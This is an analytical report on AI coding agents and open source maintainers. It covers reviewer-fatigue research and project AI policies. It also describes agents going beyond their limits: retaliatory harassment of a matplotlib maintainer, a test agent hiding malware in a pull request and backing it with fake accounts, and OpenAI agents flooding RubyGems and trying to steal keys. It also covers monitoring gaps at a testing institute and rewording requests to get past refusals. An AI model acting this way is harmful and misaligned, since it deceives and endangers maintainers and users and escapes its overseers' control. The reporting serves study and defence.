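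Departures would be stronger evidence, but only if someone found out why people left. Tidelift's figures on maintainers who quit are too old to show any effect of agents and can serve only as a baseline. People who leave also drop out of studies of review records. Yu and colleagues' sample, for example, couldn't include anyone who gave up after nine agent-authored pull requests. If the most tired reviewers leave first, the ones who remain will make reviewing look less exhausting than it is.

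Vanderose and colleagues' inference of fatigue from unexplained rejections is even weaker, because reviewers may choose to write less, as some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents did. One had replaced many separate comments on low-effort AI submissions with a single checklist, and called this fairer to the contributor and less exhausting for reviewers. A dataset would show fewer comments from this reviewer, as it would if they had stopped paying attention, even though they were saving their energy for pull requests that deserved it.

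### What experiments have tested

Experiments can measure reviewers' attention separately from code quality, because researchers can keep the code the same and know where the bugs are. Several have tested whether people read code differently when they think AI wrote it.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, to which the researchers had added faults. Humans had written all the code, but some participants saw parts of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label led people to spend more time but not to look more closely. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and use of AI. Of the two labels, only rank affected the ratings.

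In a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in Rahman and colleagues' companion paper, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed change. An AI label again had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. However, an earlier experiment with 37 students found slightly lower acceptance of work labelled as a machine's, and another, with 28 students, found that they checked code more thoroughly in some ways when they knew a language model had written it.

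These experiments give little reason to think that an AI label alone makes reviewers careless or much more careful. Yet most people in the survey said they trusted AI-written code less. Perhaps distrust has more effect on which pull requests people choose to review than on how they read them. If so, a disclosure rule might help maintainers decide what to review first without helping them find more bugs. Keeping changes simple might help more with that.

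Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, can also affect how people use AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to more minor problems but didn't help them find additional serious ones or save time. A correct AI comment about a variable name may still distract a reviewer from a missing permission check.

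Older research gives good reasons to expect reviewers' attention to fade. In Mackworth's studies of vigilance, people monitoring for rare events got worse at it over time. *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of code review from before coding agents, proposes that reviewers start with the first file in a change and have less attention left for the last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists decision fatigue as one cause of slower, less effective reviews. But some of this research assumes fatigue instead of testing for it. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) assumes that decision fatigue makes reviewers procrastinate, and designs reminders for tired reviewers on that basis.

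### Volunteers are missing from the data

Bodkin and colleagues studied AI developers' organizations, where reviewing is often part of somebody's job. The other studies of project records mix volunteers with employees, and Rahman and colleagues asked participants about their experience and country but not their pay. Applying any of these results to unpaid maintainers therefore takes some guesswork.

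Volunteers might review pull requests more or less closely than paid employees do. A volunteer may be reviewing alone after a full day's work, with no colleague to take over when the queue gets long. But a volunteer also has no manager counting merges, and can leave a pull request open for a month or close it because it looks tedious. An employee whose team has promised a feature by Friday may have more reason to approve a pull request after reading only half of it.

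Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Stenberg's team feels responsible for billions of devices, so by that reasoning it should be less prone to that bias. A maintainer who wrote a small library for fun and now gets pull requests from agents may not feel accountable to anyone.

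The direct test would be to give volunteers a realistic evening's worth of agent-authored pull requests, hide some serious bugs among them, and see whether they find fewer bugs in the tenth than in the first. None of the studies above did this. The closest they come is ten-minute reviews of short files, which are very different from a long-time sole maintainer reviewing several pull requests in one evening.

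## How have agents in public use pressed or courted maintainers?

In February 2026, a volunteer closed an AI agent's pull request, and within hours a long attack on his character appeared on the agent's website. The same month, another agent's account got small changes into 22 projects and emailed a maintainer to offer more. Neither is reported to have submitted malicious code, but the intentions of the people running them are much less clear.

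### A pull request to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) explains that the project requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, noticed that swapping one function for another would make some operations faster. Because matplotlib keeps some easy tasks for newcomers to learn on, he described the idea and measured the gain rather than making the change himself, which would have been quicker.

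On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request that made the swap. The account belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on their computer and across the internet. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was for human contributors. The agent replied in the thread with a link to a blog post about him.

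The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity, and protecting a "little fiefdom". It used his record of contributions and personal information from elsewhere online, and presented invented details as fact. Its main charge was hypocrisy. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), summarizes the charge by saying that Shambaugh's 25% speedup was merged but the agent's 36% speedup was not. But the pull request, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, took the 36% figure from benchmarks in the original issue, which Shambaugh had run himself.

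*Two Hours of War* also lists lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It suggests appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers and recording future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

Shambaugh replied in the thread that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. He wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page. The agent then published an apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, in which it called its earlier response "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending pull requests to other projects.

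Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having. Commenting on Shambaugh's second post, a reader named John objected that a human newcomer would have been annoyed to do the work for nothing, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the dispute. He has a point about the newcomer, but the maintainers reached their decision about the speedup only after further discussion, and the policy exists partly to spare volunteers that discussion for every agent's pull request.

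### The operator's account

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's explanation in a fourth post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

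The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to check for replies, answer them, and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually wrote back something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on the criticism of its attack, the operator told it to act more professionally.

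The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. In one clause of their statement, they wrote that they did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests they left out a "not".

They also shared the agent's "soul" document, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down when it was right or let humans or other AIs intimidate it. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was allowed. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

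OpenClaw agents can edit this file. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so either the agent or the operator may have written it.

These instructions help explain the attack. The agent was told to blog about its work, answer maintainers without asking first, and push back, so a post complaining about a closed pull request was close to routine. It's less obvious that the operator should have expected the agent to search through a stranger's history and speculate about his insecurities.

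### Did the agent act alone?

An AI almost certainly wrote the attack. Long posts full of research and made-up details appeared faster than a person could have produced them. Shambaugh reports in his third post that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But these records can't show who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent a message at any point. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but learned little because much of it was in response to other people.

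He considered three explanations and put odds on them.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without anyone directing or approving it | 75% | The operator's account, the combative soul document, the later apology |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could have invented the story |
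| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | No known precedent, and many supposed bots on a social network for agents were people |

These odds seem reasonable, but some of the evidence for the first explanation is weaker than it looks. Shambaugh gives weight to the soul document matching one on the agent's blog, but the operator could post to that blog, so the copies aren't independent. The apology counts against a troll who wanted a fight, but the operator's message about professionalism could have prompted it. Shambaugh has no logs apart from the public activity on GitHub. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) still reported that the agent had "allegedly" written the post, which is fair.

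The agent therefore probably acted autonomously, but this has not been established, and the conclusion relies heavily on the word of someone with a reason to play down their own part.

### An influence operation or an operator's choices?

Shambaugh described himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". He was a gatekeeper because his refusal kept code out of a very widely installed library. The posts were also meant to turn readers against him, and they raised the idea of appealing to someone with more authority.

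"Operation" implies more planning than the record supports. The apology appeared within about a day. In the xz case, the accounts that complained about Lasse Collin were apparently helping someone gain control of the project over many months, whereas MJ Rathbun was arguing about a slightly faster function. If the agent did act alone, the attack is better described as a bad way to pursue an ordinary task, and it could have worked on a maintainer who wanted the trouble to stop.

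Sceptics emphasise the person behind the agent. Daniel Feenberg, commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. Willison (2026), in a note with the same title as Shambaugh's first post, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but added that someone could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

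Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people assume, because the agent carried out the attack either way. He argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. A reader called ag replied that anyone who wanted a manipulative hit piece would instead ask for an emotional response to discrimination. That seems right, and a chatbot that refused the explicit request might well comply with the reworded one.

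Even if the operator's account is entirely true, it supports much of the sceptics' case. The operator decided that the agent should answer maintainers without checking first, and kept it running for six days after the attack. They may not have wanted to harm anyone, but they had removed the chance for someone to read the post and delete it. Shambaugh had written in the thread that responsibility rests with whoever deploys an agent. But he couldn't find the operator until they chose to write to him, and no central company could shut the agent down.

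How to prevent the next attack depends on whether the agent escalated by itself or its operator directed it to. Better instructions, or a rule that a person must approve posts about named people, might restrain an agent that escalates by itself, but neither would stop an operator who wants to harass a maintainer.

### The cost of saying no

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was an agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports. He also had the skill to write his own version of events and the time to spend hours on it that day.

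Even so, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests that people who read the attack first often believed it. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated them. The agent was not involved in this editorial failure, but Shambaugh had to deal with it as a result of closing a pull request.

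The publicity mostly favoured Shambaugh. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, for example, described the post as retribution. But part of the interest came from the novelty, and the twentieth maintainer to go through this can't expect press coverage. The sole maintainer of a small library would also have no colleagues to explain the project's policy in the thread, as one of Shambaugh's did. Collin, who answered his critics with apologies and an explanation of his health, might have found a post like this much harder to dismiss.

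Maintainers refuse a lot of agents' work, so even rare retaliation could affect them. At a hypothetical rate of one public attack per thousand refusals, a maintainer who closed ten agents' pull requests a week could expect an attack about every two years. The possibility alone may lead some maintainers to merge a harmless change they don't want, or to close the pull request without giving a reason that an agent could argue with.

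### Kai Gritun's two weeks of contributions

Some agents have approached maintainers with offers of help. In December 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment, sent prominent open source programmers unsolicited "acts of kindness", which Willison describes as time-wasting spam. Kai Gritun's approach two months later was more businesslike.

Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent. The sender mentioned its merged pull requests on OpenClaw and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues, starting small "to prove quality". Lawson works for Socket, a company that sells protection against supply-chain attacks, and Socket investigated the account.

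CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Kai Gritun's GitHub account was created on 1 February. By the middle of the month, it had opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, and 22 projects had merged 23 of its changes. Well-known projects that had accepted or were considering its work included the development tool Nx and a software kit from Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. The GitHub profile didn't mention that Kai Gritun was an AI agent, which Lawson knew only from the email.

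Socket found no malicious code, and the accepted changes had passed human review. Socket still called the activity reputation farming, meaning deliberately building a visible record of contributions to look trustworthy. Its main evidence was that Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw. That fits an ordinary attempt to find customers at least as well as preparation for an attack. An attacker would also have had little reason to tell Lawson he was dealing with an AI.

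Socket replies that this agent's instructions are "almost beside the point", because anybody could use the same method to gain trust quickly and turn it into influence or money. It compares the agent's account with Jia Tan's years of work on xz, and suggests that agents can now earn the same trust much faster.

The comparison between Kai Gritun and Jia Tan overstates what the agent achieved. Jia Tan made many changes to one project and became one of its two maintainers, while Kai Gritun had roughly one accepted change per project, and CSO Online mentions no project that gave the account merge rights. If each accepted change came from a separate pull request, about 22% of the agent's pull requests had been accepted so far, well below the roughly 40% for one-time contributors to popular projects in 2025. Some were still waiting for a decision, so the final share may have been higher.

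The agent did make it easy to build the kind of record that a stranger sees on a profile page. An operator could run fifty such accounts for months and use only the one that an overworked maintainer came to rely on. Socket has an interest in making this sound urgent, but it doesn't seem difficult to do. Eugene Neelou of Wallarm, another security company, told CSO Online that the answer was to attach machine-verifiable records to each change rather than ban AI contributors. Such records could show where a change came from but not why somebody sent it, and even the malicious TanStack releases had valid provenance.

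### When good work looks suspicious

By the summer, some maintainers had started to see even correct changes as possible signs of a bad motive. Neil, whose complaint about CV-building came out in June, had received three pull requests in which Claude fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. The fixes were harmless and correct, but Neil concluded that they weren't really about his project. He closed all three pull requests without comment, though he acknowledged that this may have been unreasonable.

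The three changes could well have come from a shy beginner with a new AI tool, since people have long started in open source by fixing typos. But merging them would have added to the sender's public record, which other maintainers might trust, and Neil didn't want his contributor list to reward people for asking an AI to fix typos. He suspects that some AI-generated security reports are also sent for credit, since a published vulnerability normally names whoever reported it. His project has sometimes declined to issue notices for minor flaws, partly because coordinating them takes so much work.

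Lamb (2026) helps maintain DataFusion and two other data-processing projects. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, he explains that he used to give new contributors priority because teaching them was an investment in the community. His review comments now often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, so he plans to concentrate on people who use the software. An agent could invent a story about using DataFusion, but a real user can usually answer questions about what went wrong and what they were trying to do. Those answers are better evidence than a record of merged pull requests, which reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey didn't trust much.

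It isn't clear how often agents have retaliated since February. On 14 November Matias (2026) asked for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, linking to Shambaugh's story, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Such a collection would probably miss maintainers who gave in quietly. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) is the most serious later report of an agent pressing a maintainer, but it concerns a model under test.

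## What happened when agents under test acted on real projects?

In July 2026 an AI agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real open source project. The maintainer refused it after a student who had come across the project raised the alarm. Two months earlier, more than 2,000 unwanted packages reached RubyGems, the registry Ruby programmers download packages from, and its team stopped accepting new users for four days. OpenAI's own agents very probably sent them. The people who dealt with these agents didn't know a research organization was running them.

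### A bug fix for myNetwork

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July, it had agents running on seven models try to break into simulated computer networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

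The most serious actions came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a GitHub project whose name happened to match. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the search led the agent to two developers unconnected to AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulation would automatically install an update to one developer's software, so malicious code in that update would let it in. The attack couldn't have helped it finish the exercise.

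The agent used an account called miraholt31 to open a single pull request on myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. The pull request fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have reached anyone working on the code and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the program. Jia Tan, by contrast, had spent over a year on useful patches before getting the right to merge changes to xz.

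The agent also wrote to both developers under invented names. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, a summary published by Socket of AISI's technical report, it sent five file transfers. Two contained malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. On another of the maintainer's projects, the agent opened an issue with hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

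### The student who read the pull request

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, found the malware and posted a warning about it on the pull request. In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), he explains that he was looking for projects to help with so he could build up his portfolio, after more than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships.

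The agent denied this and altered the code. It also used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer named Lena Brandt, to say that she had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that the agent timed this comment to look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for its verification. The thread now appeared to have two people in favour of the change and one against.

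Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked the code with Anthropic's Claude and ran it in a container, an isolated environment on his computer. The malware worked, and the agent briefly controlled the container, but the agent found no credentials and didn't get out. If Demir had run the code directly on his laptop, he might have become the attack's first victim.

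The agent rewrote the project branch to hide the evidence and claimed that the suspicious code was left over from private testing. It kept asking the maintainer to merge the pull request, but the maintainer closed it and confirmed that it contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent's whole run lasted 34.5 hours, including its search for a target and its work before it opened the pull request.

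AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but also mentions the member of the public who tested it. Reuters reports that Demir spotted it first. The maintainer might have found the malware without him, but Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer to ask. Demir was an unpaid passer-by, but the public accounts don't establish whether the maintainer was paid for any work on myNetwork.

### When they learned it was a test

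Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, because the other side was "clearly lying" to him. He was shocked when AISI told him he had been dealing with an AI. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, then told GitHub and worked with it to notify the users involved before publishing its report on 4 August. It also contacted the maintainer. Reuters identified Demir publicly on 20 August.

AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, and GitHub suspended the false accounts. AISI's public report doesn't mention offering the people affected payment, help with security checks or anything else. A check of the developers' computers would have been useful because AISI didn't know whether they had opened the files.

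Maintainers had been unwitting subjects of research before, as in the work that led to a dispute over Linux kernel patches in 2021. But AISI hadn't planned to involve any maintainers. Its agent chose them by mistake, so AISI couldn't have asked them first.

### Checks that failed at AISI

AISI had no live monitor that could stop an individual action. It learned of the attack because a general security system detected unusual data transfers leaving AISI's network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agent had already sent the pull request and argued about it in public.

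AISI had also given the agents internet access to download tools, and had accepted the risks of this with earlier models. It says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. Willison was surprised that the agents could reach the open internet so freely, but not at all surprised that they attacked once they could.

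Another mistake made the exercise harder than AISI intended. Some agents received the instructions for an easier version of the network, which ruled out the intended way in. Both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had this error. An agent that believes there is no permitted solution has more reason to look for a forbidden one, but AISI found that some agents acted outside the exercise even when they had the right instructions.

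It isn't clear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. Its reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the test. Telling an agent that the people it meets are real could help prevent a repeat if the agent was confused, but would help much less if it already knew. AISI is still studying the records.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, but as The Hacker News notes, this is "a count, not a rate". AISI's totals allow a rough comparison of rates. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the exercise in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were among Mythos 5's 43 (about 21%). None of the 44 runs with the other five models produced an unsanctioned action.

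Even these rates aren't directly comparable, because the instruction error affected only some runs and the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. When GitHub suspended one of the accounts, an agent appealed while posing as a human, so GitHub's staff also had to assess an agent's claims.

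### Two thousand packages in two days

The RubyGems incident began on 11 and 12 May, when new accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to the registry. Nobody outside OpenAI could have connected it with an AI company at the time. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld, of the RubyGems security team, announced that it was dealing with "a major malicious attack" and wrote that "The team has been on this for hours." Most of the packages seemed to target the registry itself. Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described the incident as an attack on the registry's engineers and staff.

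The team closed registration to new users that day. By 13 May it reported that the flood had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16 May. Existing users could still publish and install packages, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, and the attackers hadn't compromised any existing package. The team planned tighter limits on how quickly accounts could publish.

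Security researchers couldn't work out what the packages were for. Many of them collected public documents from the websites of British local councils. The registry's staff and volunteers had to treat the flood of packages as hostile without knowing who was behind it or what they wanted.

It's hard to say how much of this work was unpaid. In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) recalls that about 18 months earlier Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs the registry, had funded three full-time developers and seven part-time contributors across RubyGems and two related projects, and that in autumn 2025 it locked out the team that had maintained them. Arko was one of the part-timers and is in a dispute with Ruby Central, and his figures don't show who was on duty in May. Mensfeld had a job at Mend.io, a security company. The evidence therefore points to a mixed group that included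 some paid staff and was better placed than most volunteers to spend a day or more on an emergency.

### Who connected the packages to OpenAI

Four months later, three outside researchers concluded that a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents had uploaded the packages, starting with one on 5 May. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx had examined the public packages and spoken to the registry for *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). After the main flood, the agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June.

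Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. Fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and another listed a contact address beginning with "openai". Kitts and colleagues also ran some packages through an AI-text detector, which classified them as entirely AI-generated. This is weak evidence of who was responsible, because anyone can use those names and criminals use language models too.

The resemblance to another incident is more convincing. In May a group of agents took over a little-used German wiki and used it as a message board to pool answers to research tasks. OpenAI has confirmed those agents were its own. The packages and the wiki agents retrieved information in similar ways, and 1,397 packages referred to a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) adds that the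 June packages sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

Those 49 files tie OpenAI most closely to the June packages, which were a small part of the total. The May packages, which made up most of it, sought different files of a similar kind, so the case for linking them to OpenAI depends more on shared methods and on the names. That case is still strong, because anyone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to imitate behaviour that almost nobody knew about. The first package appeared six days before the researchers' earliest sighting of the agents on a wiki, and months before anyone described the wiki incident in public.

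Kitts and colleagues couldn't tell from the packages why the agents behaved this way, because they had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning. If the agents were doing research tasks like those on the wiki, they may have used the registry to get around limits on their internet access. One agent called its own code a "malicious crawler" in a comment, but didn't explain there why it went ahead.

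Besides creating spam, the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that publishes documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal keys that let RubyGems users publish. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they got any. Colby Swandale of Ruby Central called the episode a "spam-publishing campaign" in the title of an 11 September update, listed in Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* (2026). That title understates the episode if the agents did try to steal keys.

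### What OpenAI said, and when

According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack before the researchers published their findings. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possibilities and considers both bad: either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its records after two similar incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell the registry.

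By then, OpenAI had spent weeks investigating what its agents did in May. In July some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the AI company whose Transformers library receives so much AI slop. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff traced the origins of that breach to an internal test on 7 May. The first package had reached RubyGems two days before that test. In its August technical report, OpenAI called the breach "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to CyberScoop, but the RubyGems attack came earlier if Kitts and colleagues are right.

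OpenAI confirmed its part in the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial doesn't address the claim about executives.

The agents had tried to steal keys using a weakness that the registry didn't patch until July, more than two months later, and then only because someone had discovered it independently. An early warning from OpenAI could have led the registry's team straight to it. Security companies had the packages and could have noticed too, but only OpenAI had the agents' records.

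### How much was luck?

| | myNetwork | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' likely task | Break into a simulated network | Look up public information |
| What arrived | A pull request, comments, emails and files | More than 2,000 packages in two days |
| Did someone have to approve it first? | Yes | No |
| Who responded | A student and the maintainer | The registry's team |
| Who identified the source publicly | AISI, a week after discovering it | Outside researchers, four months later |

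The myNetwork attack needed a maintainer's approval, and anyone could read the public pull request and object. Both are normal in open source, so the outcome was only partly luck. But nobody had arranged for Demir to be there. Neil and other maintainers complain about people who turn up to improve their CVs, and Demir, who found the malware, was one of them. He had the skill to test it safely and the confidence to keep objecting when two accounts told him he was wrong.

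AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One success can't show how often such vigilance works. On a project that nobody else happened to be browsing, the only reviewer might have been a tired maintainer looking at a working bug fix and a second opinion in its favor.

The RubyGems registry publishes what its users upload, so nobody there had a chance to refuse the packages before they appeared. The team noticed them because there were so many. The timeline by Kitts and colleagues lists no response from the registry to the 83 packages in June.

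In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in its own tests, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In one incident, according to Gooding, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the Python registry. The package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake.

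### What the testers changed

AISI suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5, after discovering the incident. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and finer controls on agents' internet access. Staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and will check that exercises can be solved as intended. AISI may also tell agents explicitly not to deceive real people. If these measures work, they should stop most such attacks before a maintainer sees them.

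METR, a group that evaluates AI models, is due to review AISI's incident, but the two had not agreed on the scope when AISI published its report. Anthropic plans to examine the AISI transcripts for signs of misaligned behaviour. It has also given METR wide access for at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. Anthropic didn't reply to Reuters about Demir's case.

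OpenAI concluded in its August report that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment (how the models were disposed to behave) as of security. The report came out before Kitts and colleagues linked OpenAI to RubyGems.

AISI advises everyone else to maintain ordinary security practices and be careful with outside code, which Demir and the maintainer had already done. AISI is also searching old evaluations for incidents it missed, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by publication. A maintainer who had closed a strange pull request from one of AISI's agents would have had no reason to report it to AISI.

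## What rules and limits have projects adopted, and who is shut out?

Most projects with written rules on AI contributions allow them, as long as a person understands the work and takes responsibility for it. Maintainers can't easily check this, so some have begun to limit who may open pull requests and how many. These limits can save reviewers a lot of work, but they most affect newcomers, from whom projects normally recruit future maintainers.

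### What the policies ask for

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed AI help and 22% discouraged it. The policies also set conditions for contributors: 51% required them to disclose AI use, and 74% required a person to stay involved, for example by reviewing the code and being able to explain it.

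A larger study a few months later, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), searched 2,000 projects, added 36 well-known projects and organizations by hand, and collected 281 policies. For code, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI and 14.9% forbade it. Nearly half (48.8%) required disclosure, and 67.3% required a high level of human involvement.

The researchers read the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects aren't becoming more restrictive. That comparison is shaky because the earlier study counted policies that discouraged AI, while the later one counted only those that forbade it. Mastodon's policy, which generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted work, could count as restrictive in the first study but not in the second. The later sample also extends to less popular projects. It's safer to conclude only that outright bans are a minority.

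The researchers found policies in 245 of the 2,000 popular projects they searched, or about 12%, though they would have missed rules that a project keeps only on its website. Projects with policies also tend to be large, typically with 328 contributors, so these figures describe few of the small libraries maintained by one volunteer. Neither study separates paid maintainers from unpaid ones.

The rules are new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and projects had already revised about half. One project now requires proof that AI-assisted changes work, and others have extended their rules to AI-written reviews.

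Policies are stricter about conversation than about code. 27.8% of them prohibit AI-written comments and discussion, and only 13.9% explicitly allow them. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database, reserve the right to hide comments they believe an AI wrote. Such rules are understandable, since a maintainer who writes out advice for a newcomer may get a chatbot's answer back. They are harder on contributors who write poor English and use AI to translate. The maintainers of Directus, another data project, expressly permit AI translation.

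Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, looked for the reasons behind such rules in the policies of 209 projects. Maintainers wanted to protect their attention, keep someone accountable and have worthwhile conversations during review. They also worried about legal risk, quality, and newcomers no longer learning by contributing.

### From Gentoo's ban to Ghostty's public list

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, before coding agents were common. According to RedMonk, an analyst firm, the project cited copyright, quality and the environmental harm of training models. Michał Górny, who proposed the ban, also thought it was good publicity among users who like an old-school approach to software.

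The developers of NetBSD, an operating system, class AI-generated code as "tainted" and accept it only with prior written approval from the project's core team. NetBSD's licence lets people reuse its code on very loose terms, and a model might reproduce code from a project with a stricter licence. This objection would still apply if AI-written code became much better. The maintainers of Immich, a photo library, ask people not to send AI-generated pull requests because the code tends to need too much back-and-forth, a problem that a better agent might fix.

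The Linux kernel project allows AI tools but requires a person to sign off on each contribution and take legal responsibility for it. Contributors record the AI's help in an "Assisted-by:" line. The project also used to require the model's name there, but Hora and colleagues report that it recently dropped this requirement to avoid giving software companies free advertising. Without the name, it will be harder for maintainers to find out which models produce the worst patches.

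LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, also puts the burden on the contributor, who must be able to answer questions about the work. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares LLVM's policy with those of five other major open source organizations and finds that none of the six protects maintainers from excess work. RedMonk similarly complained that the big foundations' policies were mostly about licensing.

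Individual projects have set blunter rules. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025. By late January 2026, outsiders could use AI only on issues that the maintainers had already accepted. Ghostty bans people who submit bad AI-generated work and adds them to a public list that other projects can consult.

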